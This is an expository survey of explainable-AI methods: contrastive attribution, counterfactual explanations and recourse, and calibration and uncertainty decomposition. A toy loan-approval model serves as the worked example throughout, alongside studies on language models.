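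For example, we can compare the refused applicant with someone who has the same income and debt but three years in the job, for whom the model returns "refer". θ is "one year in the job", θ′ is "three years in the job", and χ is "an income of $30,000 and a debt of $20,000". The context has to include both figures because three years in the job would lead to "approve" if the income were $60,000 or the debt were zero. In an example from Geibinger and colleagues, "cannot fly" does not distinguish a cat from a dog, but it may be needed in the context to distinguish both from crows. The gap 2 − T has no such context, because it ignores the approve score.

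For a question about one case, we drop S′ from the definition and look for a contrasting statement that could be true. In a variant, we look for the smallest change to the case itself. If the description of the case fixes every feature, the result is a smallest formal contrastive explanation (CXp), a set of features that can change the output while all other features stay fixed.

These guarantees are hard to compute, whereas a score gap takes one subtraction. Geibinger and colleagues prove that several versions of the problem are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts them in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Roughly, a program has to search for an answer and, for each candidate, rule out every possible exception.

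### Why one word rather than another

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities, so almost any prediction has many plausible foils. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give most weight to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That does not explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the foil, the important word is "dog", and with "walking" it is "stop". In a similar example from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), a model reads a letter and predicts that a family will travel "by train". The paper suggests that the writer's promise to meet them at the train station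 explains why the answer was not "on foot".

Alon Jacovi and colleagues had already worked on text classifiers in 2021. According to Yin and Neubig, they erased a feature from the input, kept only the part of the model's internal representation that separates the two classes, and compared the probabilities of those classes before and after. Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods to language models. The simplest deletes one input token at a time and measures how far the gap falls:

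contribution of a token = (target − foil, with the token) − (target − foil, without it)

Here "target" and "foil" stand for the model's scores for the two words. This method needs a separate run for every token, so the other two use gradients instead. Gradients estimate how quickly the gap between these scores would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly.

To test the methods, Yin and Neubig took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which is correct. They wrote rules to find this evidence in 12 types of sentence, and checked whether each method ranked it highly for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Contrastive explanations did better overall, while ordinary ones sometimes did no better than random numbers. In most cases, the advantage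 was larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

In this test, an explanation can identify the word that grammatically determines the choice and still be unfaithful, because the model may have chosen correctly for some other reason. The test also favored the contrastive methods, because the foil differed from the target only in the grammatical property at issue. This is less of a problem, since a user who names a foil gives the method the same help.

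*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) follows each token's contribution through the network's layers to the final score. A token's contribution to the gap is its contribution to the target's score minus its contribution to the foil's. On the same kind of test, with six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the method matched the grammatical evidence better than gradients or deletion did. All of these models are far smaller than current ones, and the method needs access to internal numbers that companies rarely release for their strongest models.

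Language models also often pick words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If the loan model worked this way, the same applicant would sometimes get "refer" instead of "refuse". Lewis argued that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because everything before the outcome would have been the same in either case. Contrastive attribution can explain why "refuse" was more probable than "refer", but not why a particular draw produced "refuse".

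### Features whose absence matters

A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because a patient with a cough and a fever has no phlegm or chills. Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues used this example in 2018 to introduce pertinent negatives, features whose absence is necessary for the output. Their algorithm searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change the output. They tried it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, where the additions were pen strokes. For instance, a line across the top of a 4 can make it a 9.

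Absence is easy to define for these images because a pixel value of zero means no ink. In tabular data, zero may be an ordinary value, so the same group's 2019 version for such data lets each feature have its own value that counts as absent.

A more general difficulty is what Lavelle and colleagues call the many absences problem. Suppose milk went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had, but nobody would accept her omission as an explanation. Lavelle and colleagues argue that the contrastive question, understood in its context, determines which absences are relevant. Algorithms for pertinent negatives avoid most of the problem by considering only the model's own features and preferring small additions.

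They do not need a foil from the user either, since any change of output will do. If we count one year in the job as equal to $10,000, the smallest addition that changes the refused applicant's output is slightly more than one extra year, which produces "refer". The algorithm has then chosen "refer" as the foil, so an applicant who wanted to know why they were not approved is told why they were not referred.

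### When nobody states the foil

When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton famously said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. People often leave the foil out of why-questions, as they did in most of the questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' robot study.

A system that receives such a question can ask the user to choose a foil, as Lim and Dey's prototype did with its menu. It can also pick one by a rule, such as taking the output with the second-highest score, or try to predict what the user expected. Attribution methods usually leave the comparison implicit in their baseline, the reference input against which they measure each feature.

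In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg showed 51 participants 15 short scenes, each followed by a why-question, and asked which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. In one scene, Sally opens a window. "Why did Sally open the window?" might mean why Sally did it rather than Frank, why she did not leave it shut, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead.

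Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted the choice of foil, accounting for 67% of the variation. Expectations before the event accounted for 33%, and closeness for 37%. People thus seem to choose the foil by looking back from the outcome. The output with a model's second-highest score is the one the model nearly returned, which may not be what a user thinks could have happened.

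The researchers gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched that of most people in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10, and two smaller models' in 6 and 5. These figures may understate what current systems can do, because the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions.

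A wrong guess can do real harm even if the explanation is faithful. Suppose that the refused applicant wants to know why the output was not "approve", but the system picks "refer" as the foil and cites the short time in the job. The applicant decides to wait. After two more years the output is "refer", and it will never become "approve" through waiting alone, because

refer − approve = (D + T − 1) − (I + T − 3) = D − I + 2 = 1

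which does not contain T. Only a higher income or a lower debt can close that gap. Checking the explanation against the model would not reveal the mistake, since time in the job really is what separates "refuse" from "refer". If the system instead writes "refused rather than referred, because of only one year in the job", the applicant can at least see that it has answered the wrong question.

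## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation shows how much higher the refused applicant's income, or how much lower their debt, would have to be for the output to be "approve". With a debt of $20,000 and one year in the job, the refuse score is 3 and the approve score is I − 2, where I is income in tens of thousands of dollars, so any income above $50,000 would lead to approval. If the debt were only $10,000, the refuse score would be 2, and an income above $40,000 would be enough. Many such statements are true, and most methods pick the one that changes the actual case least. This idea comes from a philosophical theory of sentences of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so".

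### Closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker published the theory in 1968, and David Lewis his own version in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes it as arguably the most popular account among philosophers. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Among the worlds where A holds, some are closest to the actual world, and "If A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all of those. To judge what would have happened if a glass had fallen, we consider worlds like ours except for the fall, and ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass.

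On this theory, adding a condition to the if-clause can change whether a counterfactual is true. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" may be true, while "If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have won the race" is false. In the closest worlds where I am an Olympic athlete, my leg is not broken.

Sometimes there is no closest world. For "if the income had been above $50,000", a world where the income is $50,001 is closer than one where it is $50,002, and if income can take any value, there is always a closer world still. Lewis therefore required only that some world with both A and B be closer than any world with A but not B. An algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient income has the same problem, and has to stop slightly above the threshold.

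It is harder to say what makes one world closer than another. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, notes that philosophers usually weigh different kinds of similarity against each other, and gives counterexamples to the weights Lewis proposed. Closeness also depends on context. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, Caesar is in charge during the Korean War. We might say he would have used the atom bomb if we were discussing his brutality, or catapults if we were discussing his choice of weapons.

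### Turning closeness into a calculation

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning in 2014, according to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025). David Martens and Foster Provost took a model that labelled websites as adult content and explained each label by finding words whose removal would change it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell extended the approach to numerical features in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly with European data protection law in mind.

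One account of counterfactual explanations adapts a condition that some philosophers place on knowledge, that a person who knows something would not have believed it had it been false. In the adapted version, a fact explains a belief if the person would not have held the belief without that fact. For machine learning, the model's output takes the place of the belief. Such an explanation can be correct even when the belief or output is wrong.

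To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- **Target:** y′ is the score we want, and f(x′) is the score that the model gives to the candidate x′. The squared difference is a penalty for missing the target.
- **Distance:** d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the actual input x.
- **Weight:** λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance. The search starts with a low λ and raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

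For the refused applicant, let f be the approve score minus the refuse score, and let the target be 0, where the two scores are equal. If only income may change, f is I − 5 and the distance is I − 3, so the search minimises λ(I − 5)² + (I − 3). The minimum is at I = 5 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1 the answer is $45,000, which is well short of approval. With λ = 10 it is $49,500, and with λ = 100 it is $49,950. We can get past the threshold by setting the target slightly higher. A target of 0.1 raises the answer for λ = 100 to $50,950, and the model approves.

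The tools that adjust a neural network's weights during training can also run this search by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input instead. The target can also be a probability rather than an output. In one example, Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring a patient's diabetes risk score to 0.5.

### How the distance selects an answer

Distance between inputs takes the place of closeness between possible worlds. It is much simpler because it compares only the numbers entered into the model, but someone still has to choose how to measure it. The table gives three changes, each just enough to get the refused applicant approved, and measures distance by counting $10,000 and one year in the job as one unit each.

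| Change | Features changed | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to just over $50,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Income to just over $40,000, debt to $10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Income to just over $36,667, debt to $13,333, time in the job to one year and eight months | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |

A method that counts changed features picks the first row, because no other single feature can bring approval. A method that adds up the squared changes picks the third row, which spreads the change over all the features, because squaring penalises large changes. If the changes are added up without squaring, the three rows tie. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, but Lewis allowed ties, and the tie in the loan model gives some support to Lewis.

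The units matter as much as the formula. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies among people in the data, and then adding up the results. Suppose that a lender's past applicants typically vary by $20,000 in income, $10,000 in debt and one year in the job. Changing income then adds the least to the total, and the nearest counterfactual is an income just over $50,000. If another lender's applicants vary by $10,000 in income and $20,000 in debt, the nearest counterfactual is to have no debt and earn slightly more than $30,000. The two lenders could use the same model and still give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from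 the applicant's point of view. They suggest measuring how much money, effort or time each change would take, but this varies from person to person and a lender rarely knows it.

Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance affects counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the counterfactual found with plain squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. For another student, it had a grade average of −1.6. Plain squared distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large changes, although grades have a much narrower range. With the scaled sum, the first student's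 grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.

The same experiment shows why one counterfactual can mislead. For the two Black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score, which shows that the prediction depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals, under the scaled sum, changed only the exam score. A white student reading one of these could easily conclude that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts an output depends on. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This seems right for a person who wants to understand a decision, though each additional one reveals more of a model that the lender may want to keep secret.

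### Inputs that could not occur

A counterfactual should describe a possible world, but a list of numbers can be close to the actual input without describing a possible person. Before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values, their search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The problem is more serious for image classifiers, where a change too small for people to notice can produce a completely different label. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues point out that it is essentially a counterfactual under another name. Such a perturbation doesn't help someone who wants to know what would have made the picture show something else.

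Many methods therefore require the counterfactual to resemble cases in the training data. This plausibility constraint usually makes the counterfactual more distant. In the invented records used earlier, half the applicants had the same figures as the refused one, and the rest differed only in earning $60,000 and owing nothing. Nobody earned just over $50,000 and owed $20,000. If the method can return only recorded cases, the refused applicant's counterfactual is an income of $60,000 and no debt, which is 5 units away instead of 2. The applicant is then told about far larger changes than the model requires.

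Which answer is better depends on its use. The nearer answer states an exact fact about the model, even if its combination of values is unusual. The recorded case shows a situation that some people have been in, but not how the applicant could reach it.

### From changed inputs to actions

An applicant who learns that an income of $55,000 would have led to approval will probably try to earn that much. The explanation is correct, because with one year in the job the approve score would be 5.5 + 1 − 3 = 3.5, against 3 for "refuse". But if the applicant gets the higher income by changing jobs, time in the job drops to zero, the approve score is 5.5 + 0 − 3 = 2.5, and the model still refuses.

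The example follows one from Barocas and colleagues, who also consider an applicant who stays in the same job and waits for a raise. Waiting adds to time in the job, so a smaller raise is enough. In the loan model, an applicant who stays one more year needs an income just over $40,000, while one who changes jobs needs more than $60,000 to be approved at once. "Earn more than $50,000" is therefore too low a target for an applicant who changes jobs and higher than necessary for one who stays.

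The refusal after the job change does not make the original explanation false. The situation is like that of the athlete with the broken leg:

- If the income had been $55,000, the output would have been "approve" (3.5 against 3).
- If the income had been $55,000 and the applicant had just changed jobs, it would have been "refuse" (3 against 2.5).
- If, in addition, the debt had been $10,000, it would have been "approve" again (2.5 against 2).

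Wachter and colleagues' definition covers only the first case, because it requires that "all other variables had remained constant". People can easily overlook this condition, especially if the explanation does not mention the features that have to stay the same. An applicant may not know that the model uses time in the job. A lender could prevent this mistake by adding "provided that you still have at least one year in your job".

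Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose a more general remedy, which is to search for actions instead of changed inputs. They treat an action as an intervention in a causal model of the world, and the features it affects then change too. In their main example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would ask for a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The calculation has three steps:

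1. **Abduction:** Work out what is particular to this applicant. The balance is $2,500 more than 30% of the salary.
2. **Action:** Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. **Prediction:** Recalculate everything that depends on the salary. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, instead of the $25,000 that the counterfactual explanation suggested. Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest action A that satisfies

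h(features after A) ≠ h(features now)

where h is the model's decision. They prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed, in general, to produce the promised input only if those features have no effects on other features. When there are such effects, the person may still succeed, as with the savings, but there is no guarantee.

Karimi and colleagues also tested the method on 50 people whom a model had classed as bad risks, using a well-known set of German credit records. Actions taken directly from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than the best interventions for one type of model, and 65% more for another. For one man of 32, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. The best intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less credit, which also shortened the repayment period. The direction of this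 result was certain in advance, because the best intervention is by definition the allowed action that works with the least effort. The percentages depend on the causal model, for which the researchers assumed which features influence which and estimated the strengths from the data. They also depend on a measure of effort that puts six years of waiting and a smaller loan on the same scale.

The framework usefully distinguishes features nobody can change, such as race, from those that can change but can't be set directly, such as a credit score, and those people can change directly, such as a bank balance. To improve a credit score, a recommendation has to target whatever influences it. The 2020 paper leaves the job change to later work because it assumes that each action changes one feature directly, while finding a better-paid job alters both income and length of employment. One could handle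 this by adding the job itself to the causal model as a cause of both features.

The main weakness is the need for a true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues admit is rarely available. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers can learn one from data if no hidden factor influences several of the variables, but that this assumption may be unrealistic. Karimi and colleagues reply that people who use ordinary counterfactual explanations as advice also make a causal assumption, that each feature can change without affecting the others. This is a good reply, because an uncertain estimate of how a job change affects length of employment is better than assuming it has no effect.

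Wachter and colleagues deliberately treated features as independent, and this assumption is right for contesting a decision. Suppose the applicant already earned $55,000 but the lender had recorded $30,000 by mistake. Correcting the record changes only the income, and the output becomes "approve". The applicant can therefore use the counterfactual to show that the error affected the decision, even though it fails as advice to someone changing jobs.

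### Searching for the "if" or estimating the "then"

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, also relies on counterfactuals but uses them in the opposite direction. Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. In causal inference, researchers choose the "if" and estimate the "then", such as how many borrowers would have defaulted if all of them had received a $10,000 raise. In explainable AI, the "then" is given, such as "approve", and the method searches for an "if" that leads to it. The word "counterfactual" usually refers to an outcome that did not happen in causal inference, and to a changed input in explainable AI.

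The evidence also differs. Researchers in causal inference cannot observe the same borrower both with and without the raise at the same time, so they compare groups, report averages with standard errors, and rely on assumptions they cannot fully test. A lender can run the model on both inputs and get an exact answer for one applicant. The remaining questions are whether the changed input is realistic, how close it is to the original, and how many features it changes.

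Shmueli and colleagues classify counterfactual explanations as based on correlation rather than causation. This is fair for claims about borrowers but not for claims about the model. The statement "an income of $55,000 would have changed the output" is causal when it is about the model, because it describes the result of intervening on an input.

Recourse combines the two directions. It fixes the output "approve" and searches for an action that leads to it, which requires estimating how each candidate action would change the applicant's income, debt and time in the job. The search uses a known model, but estimating these effects is ordinary causal inference, with the usual uncertainty.

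### When the lender retrains the model

Actions take time, and the model may change before the applicant returns. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Suppose the applicant stays in the job for another year and gets a raise to $41,000. Under the original formulas, the approve score is 4.1 + 2 − 3 = 3.1, and the other two scores are both 3. But if the lender has retrained the model and the approve score is now I + T − 3.5, it comes to only 2.6, and the applicant doesn't get the loan.

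The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies just beyond the point where the output changes. An income of $46,000 would still have been enough after the retraining. A lender could build in such a margin, but it would then be asking for almost $6,000 more than the original model required, and the margin might still be too small. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. That would move the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, who at least decides when to retrain.

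Claims that a method is "robust" or "stable" need care because researchers use these words for different properties. Shmueli and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if it survives changes to the model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses stability for the requirement that similar inputs receive similar explanations. A method could have either property without the other.

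### Properties that no method can combine

Amgoud and Cooper state nine desirable properties of a method as axioms and prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them. Their proofs cover any model whose features have finitely many possible values, which includes the loan model if the lender limits and rounds the figures.

Four of the axioms are enough to show the problem:

- **Success:** Every input gets at least one explanation.
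- **Novelty:** The explanation contains only values that the actual input does not have.
- **Weak Validity:** Putting these values into the actual input changes the output.
- **Strong Validity:** No input with these values gets the original output, whatever its other features are.

Success, Novelty and Strong Validity cannot all hold for every model. The XOR function is a counterexample. For the inputs 0 and 0, it returns 0. Changing the first input to 1 changes the output, but "the first input is 1" does not rule out an output of 0, because XOR also returns 0 for 1 and 1. The same is true of the second input, and changing both leaves the output at 0. Replacing Strong Validity with Weak Validity removes the conflict.

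XOR also shows why a method cannot always give the same explanation to everyone with the same output. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce 0, but any value that would be a change for one is already present in the other. A lender who wants to give all refused applicants the same explanation may therefore be unable to tell each of them what to change.

Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual from the nine axioms. Necessary reasons are features of the actual case without which the output would have been different, and sufficient reasons are values that would have led to a different output. "Sceptical" describes a change that is guaranteed to alter the output, and "credulous" describes one that alters it in at least one case.

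| Type | What it contains | Example for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values shared by every case with this output | None |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Values of this case that cannot all change without changing the output | None, since an income of $40,000, for example, still leads to "refuse" |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that rule out this output for everyone | An income of $65,000 with a debt of $20,000 |
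| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but using only new values | Three years in the job |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the output in this case | An income of $55,000 |

No applicant with three years in the job is refused, because the "refer" score is then always one point higher than the "refuse" score. But the axioms require only that the output change, and this applicant's would change to "refer". Someone who wants approval would need a version of the axioms that specifies the target output.

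Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, the only type in the table that is always available and consists entirely of new values. However, such a reason may stop working when another feature changes, as happened to the applicant who changed jobs. An income of $55,000 with a debt of $10,000 would have been safer, because the model approves that combination however long the applicant has been in the job.

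They suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They base this on earlier psychological research about concise explanations, not on a test of the five types. The suggestion is also doubtful for features such as income, because a small change usually does not alter the output, so a necessary reason will seldom exist. Practical restrictions can rule out even credulous reasons, for instance when the output would change only with a feature that nobody can change at will, such as age.

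Amgoud and Cooper also compare how hard it is to check claims about counterfactuals when the model is a logical formula with yes-or-no features. Checking that a counterfactual changes the output takes one run of the model. Checking that no other counterfactual is closer is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An applicant with access to such a model could easily confirm that a suggested change works, but might have no practical way to confirm that no smaller change would.

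## Epistemic explanations: how far to believe the output

An applicant can know exactly what made the model return "refuse", and what would have changed the output, without knowing whether the output is right. A manager deciding whether to let the refusal stand wants grounds for believing that a loan officer would refuse too. Hempel called a request for such grounds a reason-seeking or epistemic question. Knowing only that the refuse score was 3 doesn't help the manager, but knowing that officers refused most past applicants with that score does.

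### What "epistemic" can mean

At least three things count as epistemic explanations of an output:

- **A statement of confidence:** "Refuse" has a probability of 66.5%.
- **Evidence that the output is right:** Officers refused 66 of the last 100 applicants for whom the model gave this probability.
- **An account of why confidence is high or low:** The probability is no higher because "refer" scored only one point less.

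A lender can have any of these without the others. For example, a model may have an excellent record without returning percentages, or it may return percentages that nobody has checked.

Philosophers also use "epistemic" for a theory of what explanation is. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, describes an "epistemic conception", on which explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. He preferred the "ontic conception", on which explaining an event means showing how it fits into the patterns of the objective world. The two conceptions differ on whether the laws of physics can explain an atom's radioactive decay when that decay was improbable. Someone who agrees with Salmon can still ask an epistemic question in Hempel's sense, because asking for grounds does not commit anyone to a theory of explanation.

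Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an explanation has to tell the listener something they did not already know. "The debt was $20,000" may explain the refusal to a manager who has not seen the form, but not to the clerk who typed in the figure.

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, also apply "epistemic uncertainty" to people's difficulty in understanding how a model works. They point out that explanations can add to this difficulty when a rule that describes the model accurately around one case contradicts a rule for a neighbouring case where the two rules overlap. Their method narrows such rules, which reduced their measure of contradiction by an average of 10.6%.

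### Checking confidence against the record

Softmax turns any three scores into percentages, but the calculation doesn't make those percentages match how often the outputs are right. To check the 66.5%, the lender has to collect past cases to which the model gave that probability and count how many the officers refused. The model is well calibrated for such cases if they refused about two-thirds, and overconfident by 16.5 percentage points if they refused only half.

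The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises these gaps in one number. One sorts past outputs into groups, or bins, by their confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where n is the number of outputs, nₘ is the number in bin m, accuracyₘ is the share of those that were right, and confidenceₘ is their average confidence. Suppose the lender has 200 past outputs:

| Outputs in the bin | Average confidence | Share that were right | Gap in percentage points |
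|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.5% | 50% | 16.5 |
| 60 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 40 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 16.5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9.75 percentage points.

A model can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If officers refuse 60% of all applicants, a model that returns "refuse" with 60% confidence for everyone has an ECE of zero, but its output does not distinguish strong applications from weak ones.

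Errors can also cancel within a bin. An applicant who earns $60,000, owes $50,000 and has one year in the job has scores of 6, 5 and 4, so the probability of "refuse" is again 66.5%. Suppose that officers refuse 85 of 100 applicants like the original one and 48 of 100 like this one. Together that is 133 of 200, or exactly 66.5%, although the figure is far off for each group. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) makes the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case rather than on average.

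The lender could instead look up the record for applicants with similar features. This is better evidence if there are enough such applicants, but requiring a closer match leaves fewer of them. The record also depends on officers continuing to review applications. If the lender lets the model decide alone, nobody finds out what an officer would have done, and the record gradually goes out of date.

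A good track record can justify believing an output even if nobody understands the model. This follows from reliabilism, the theory in epistemology that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt this view when they rely on machine learning.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

An output can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what the model predicts, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but checking a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

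In the loan example, officers may treat two applicants with the same three figures differently, perhaps because they notice other things in the application. More records of the same kind would not remove this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises for an applicant who earns $200,000, owes $190,000 and has one year in the job, because nobody in the invented records used earlier was like this. The scores are 20, 19 and 18, so the model gives "refuse" a probability of 66.5%, the same as for an applicant similar to those in the records.

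The boundary between the two types of uncertainty depends on the setting. If officers consider savings, which the model does not use, their decisions look partly random. Adding savings as a feature would remove some of that randomness, but the model would need more data to learn how savings affect decisions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither type is absolute.

To separate them, researchers often train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting points or in the data they learn from. The idea is that the models will agree where the data leave little room for disagreement, and diverge elsewhere. The standard calculation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

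H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when one output has all the probability, and 1 bit when two outputs have 50% each. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the decomposition, which in words is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + remainder

The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, which grows as the members disagree more, represents epistemic uncertainty. This remainder is an estimate of the mutual information between the output and the model's parameters.

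Suppose two models each predict only whether an officer will refuse:

| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $30,000 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Earns $200,000 | 95% | 38% | 66.5% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The models' average prediction is the same for both applicants, but their individual predictions differ only for the second. The lender could send that application to an officer and collect more records of high earners with large debts.

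### Whether the entropy calculation works

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. Suppose all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label is the same, and a hidden coin toss decided which. A prediction for the second region has one bit of uncertainty. All of it is epistemic by this measure, because knowing the result of the hidden toss would remove it. Yet more data from the first region would not reduce it at all, while a single observation from the second would remove it.

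Young grants that there is no contradiction if "more data" is meant to include data from elsewhere, but notes that in practice people use the measure to decide when to collect more of the same data. A lender whose applicants all have one year in the job could double its records and still learn nothing about people with ten years. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

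His results on ensembles are more worrying in practice. Under one kind of training, the members' disagreement falls towards zero although the true epistemic uncertainty has not changed. In one experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude. Under another kind, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights, at a scale the developer sets. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a related finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that estimated epistemic uncertainty shrank as models grew, even when training data were limited. So the two models in the table might have agreed about the applicant with $200,000 only because of how the lender trained them.

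*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two words for too many different quantities. The entropy calculation, for instance, only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. The paper proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. A lender that loses more from a wrongful refusal than from an unnecessary referral would measure uncertainty differently from one that loses the same amount from both.

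There is also evidence that the two parts are hard to tell apart in practice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the rank correlation between them was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Because they rank the photographs in nearly the same order, they are of little use for distinguishing noisy photographs from unfamiliar ones. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which uses variance instead of entropy, reports that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when there is substantial noise in the data.

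Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty may work better when developers build the separation into the model. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and trains the model to predict ambiguity separately. It reports that the epistemic estimate followed the model's errors, while the ambiguity prediction followed ambiguity in the inputs.

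The distinction seems sound, since looking up "kichwa" is different from tossing a coin. But the entropy calculation is weak evidence about any single output. A lender that wants to know whether an applicant is unfamiliar would do well to count the similar people in its records.

### Which features make an output uncertain

A doctor who learns that a diagnosis is uncertain may want to know which symptom or test result is responsible. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, answer with a counterfactual. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), looks for a small change to the input that would make the output more certain. It minimises

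H(y | x′) + d(x′, x)

where H(y | x′) is the uncertainty of the output for the changed input x′, and d(x′, x) is the distance from the original input x.

CLUE uses a second network that has learned to compress inputs into a few numbers and rebuild them. The search adjusts these numbers, rebuilds the input, measures the uncertainty and repeats. Adjusting the features directly could produce an adversarial perturbation. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, changing the pixels directly to reduce uncertainty produced what looked like noise, while CLUE produced a plausible digit with its lower part corrected.

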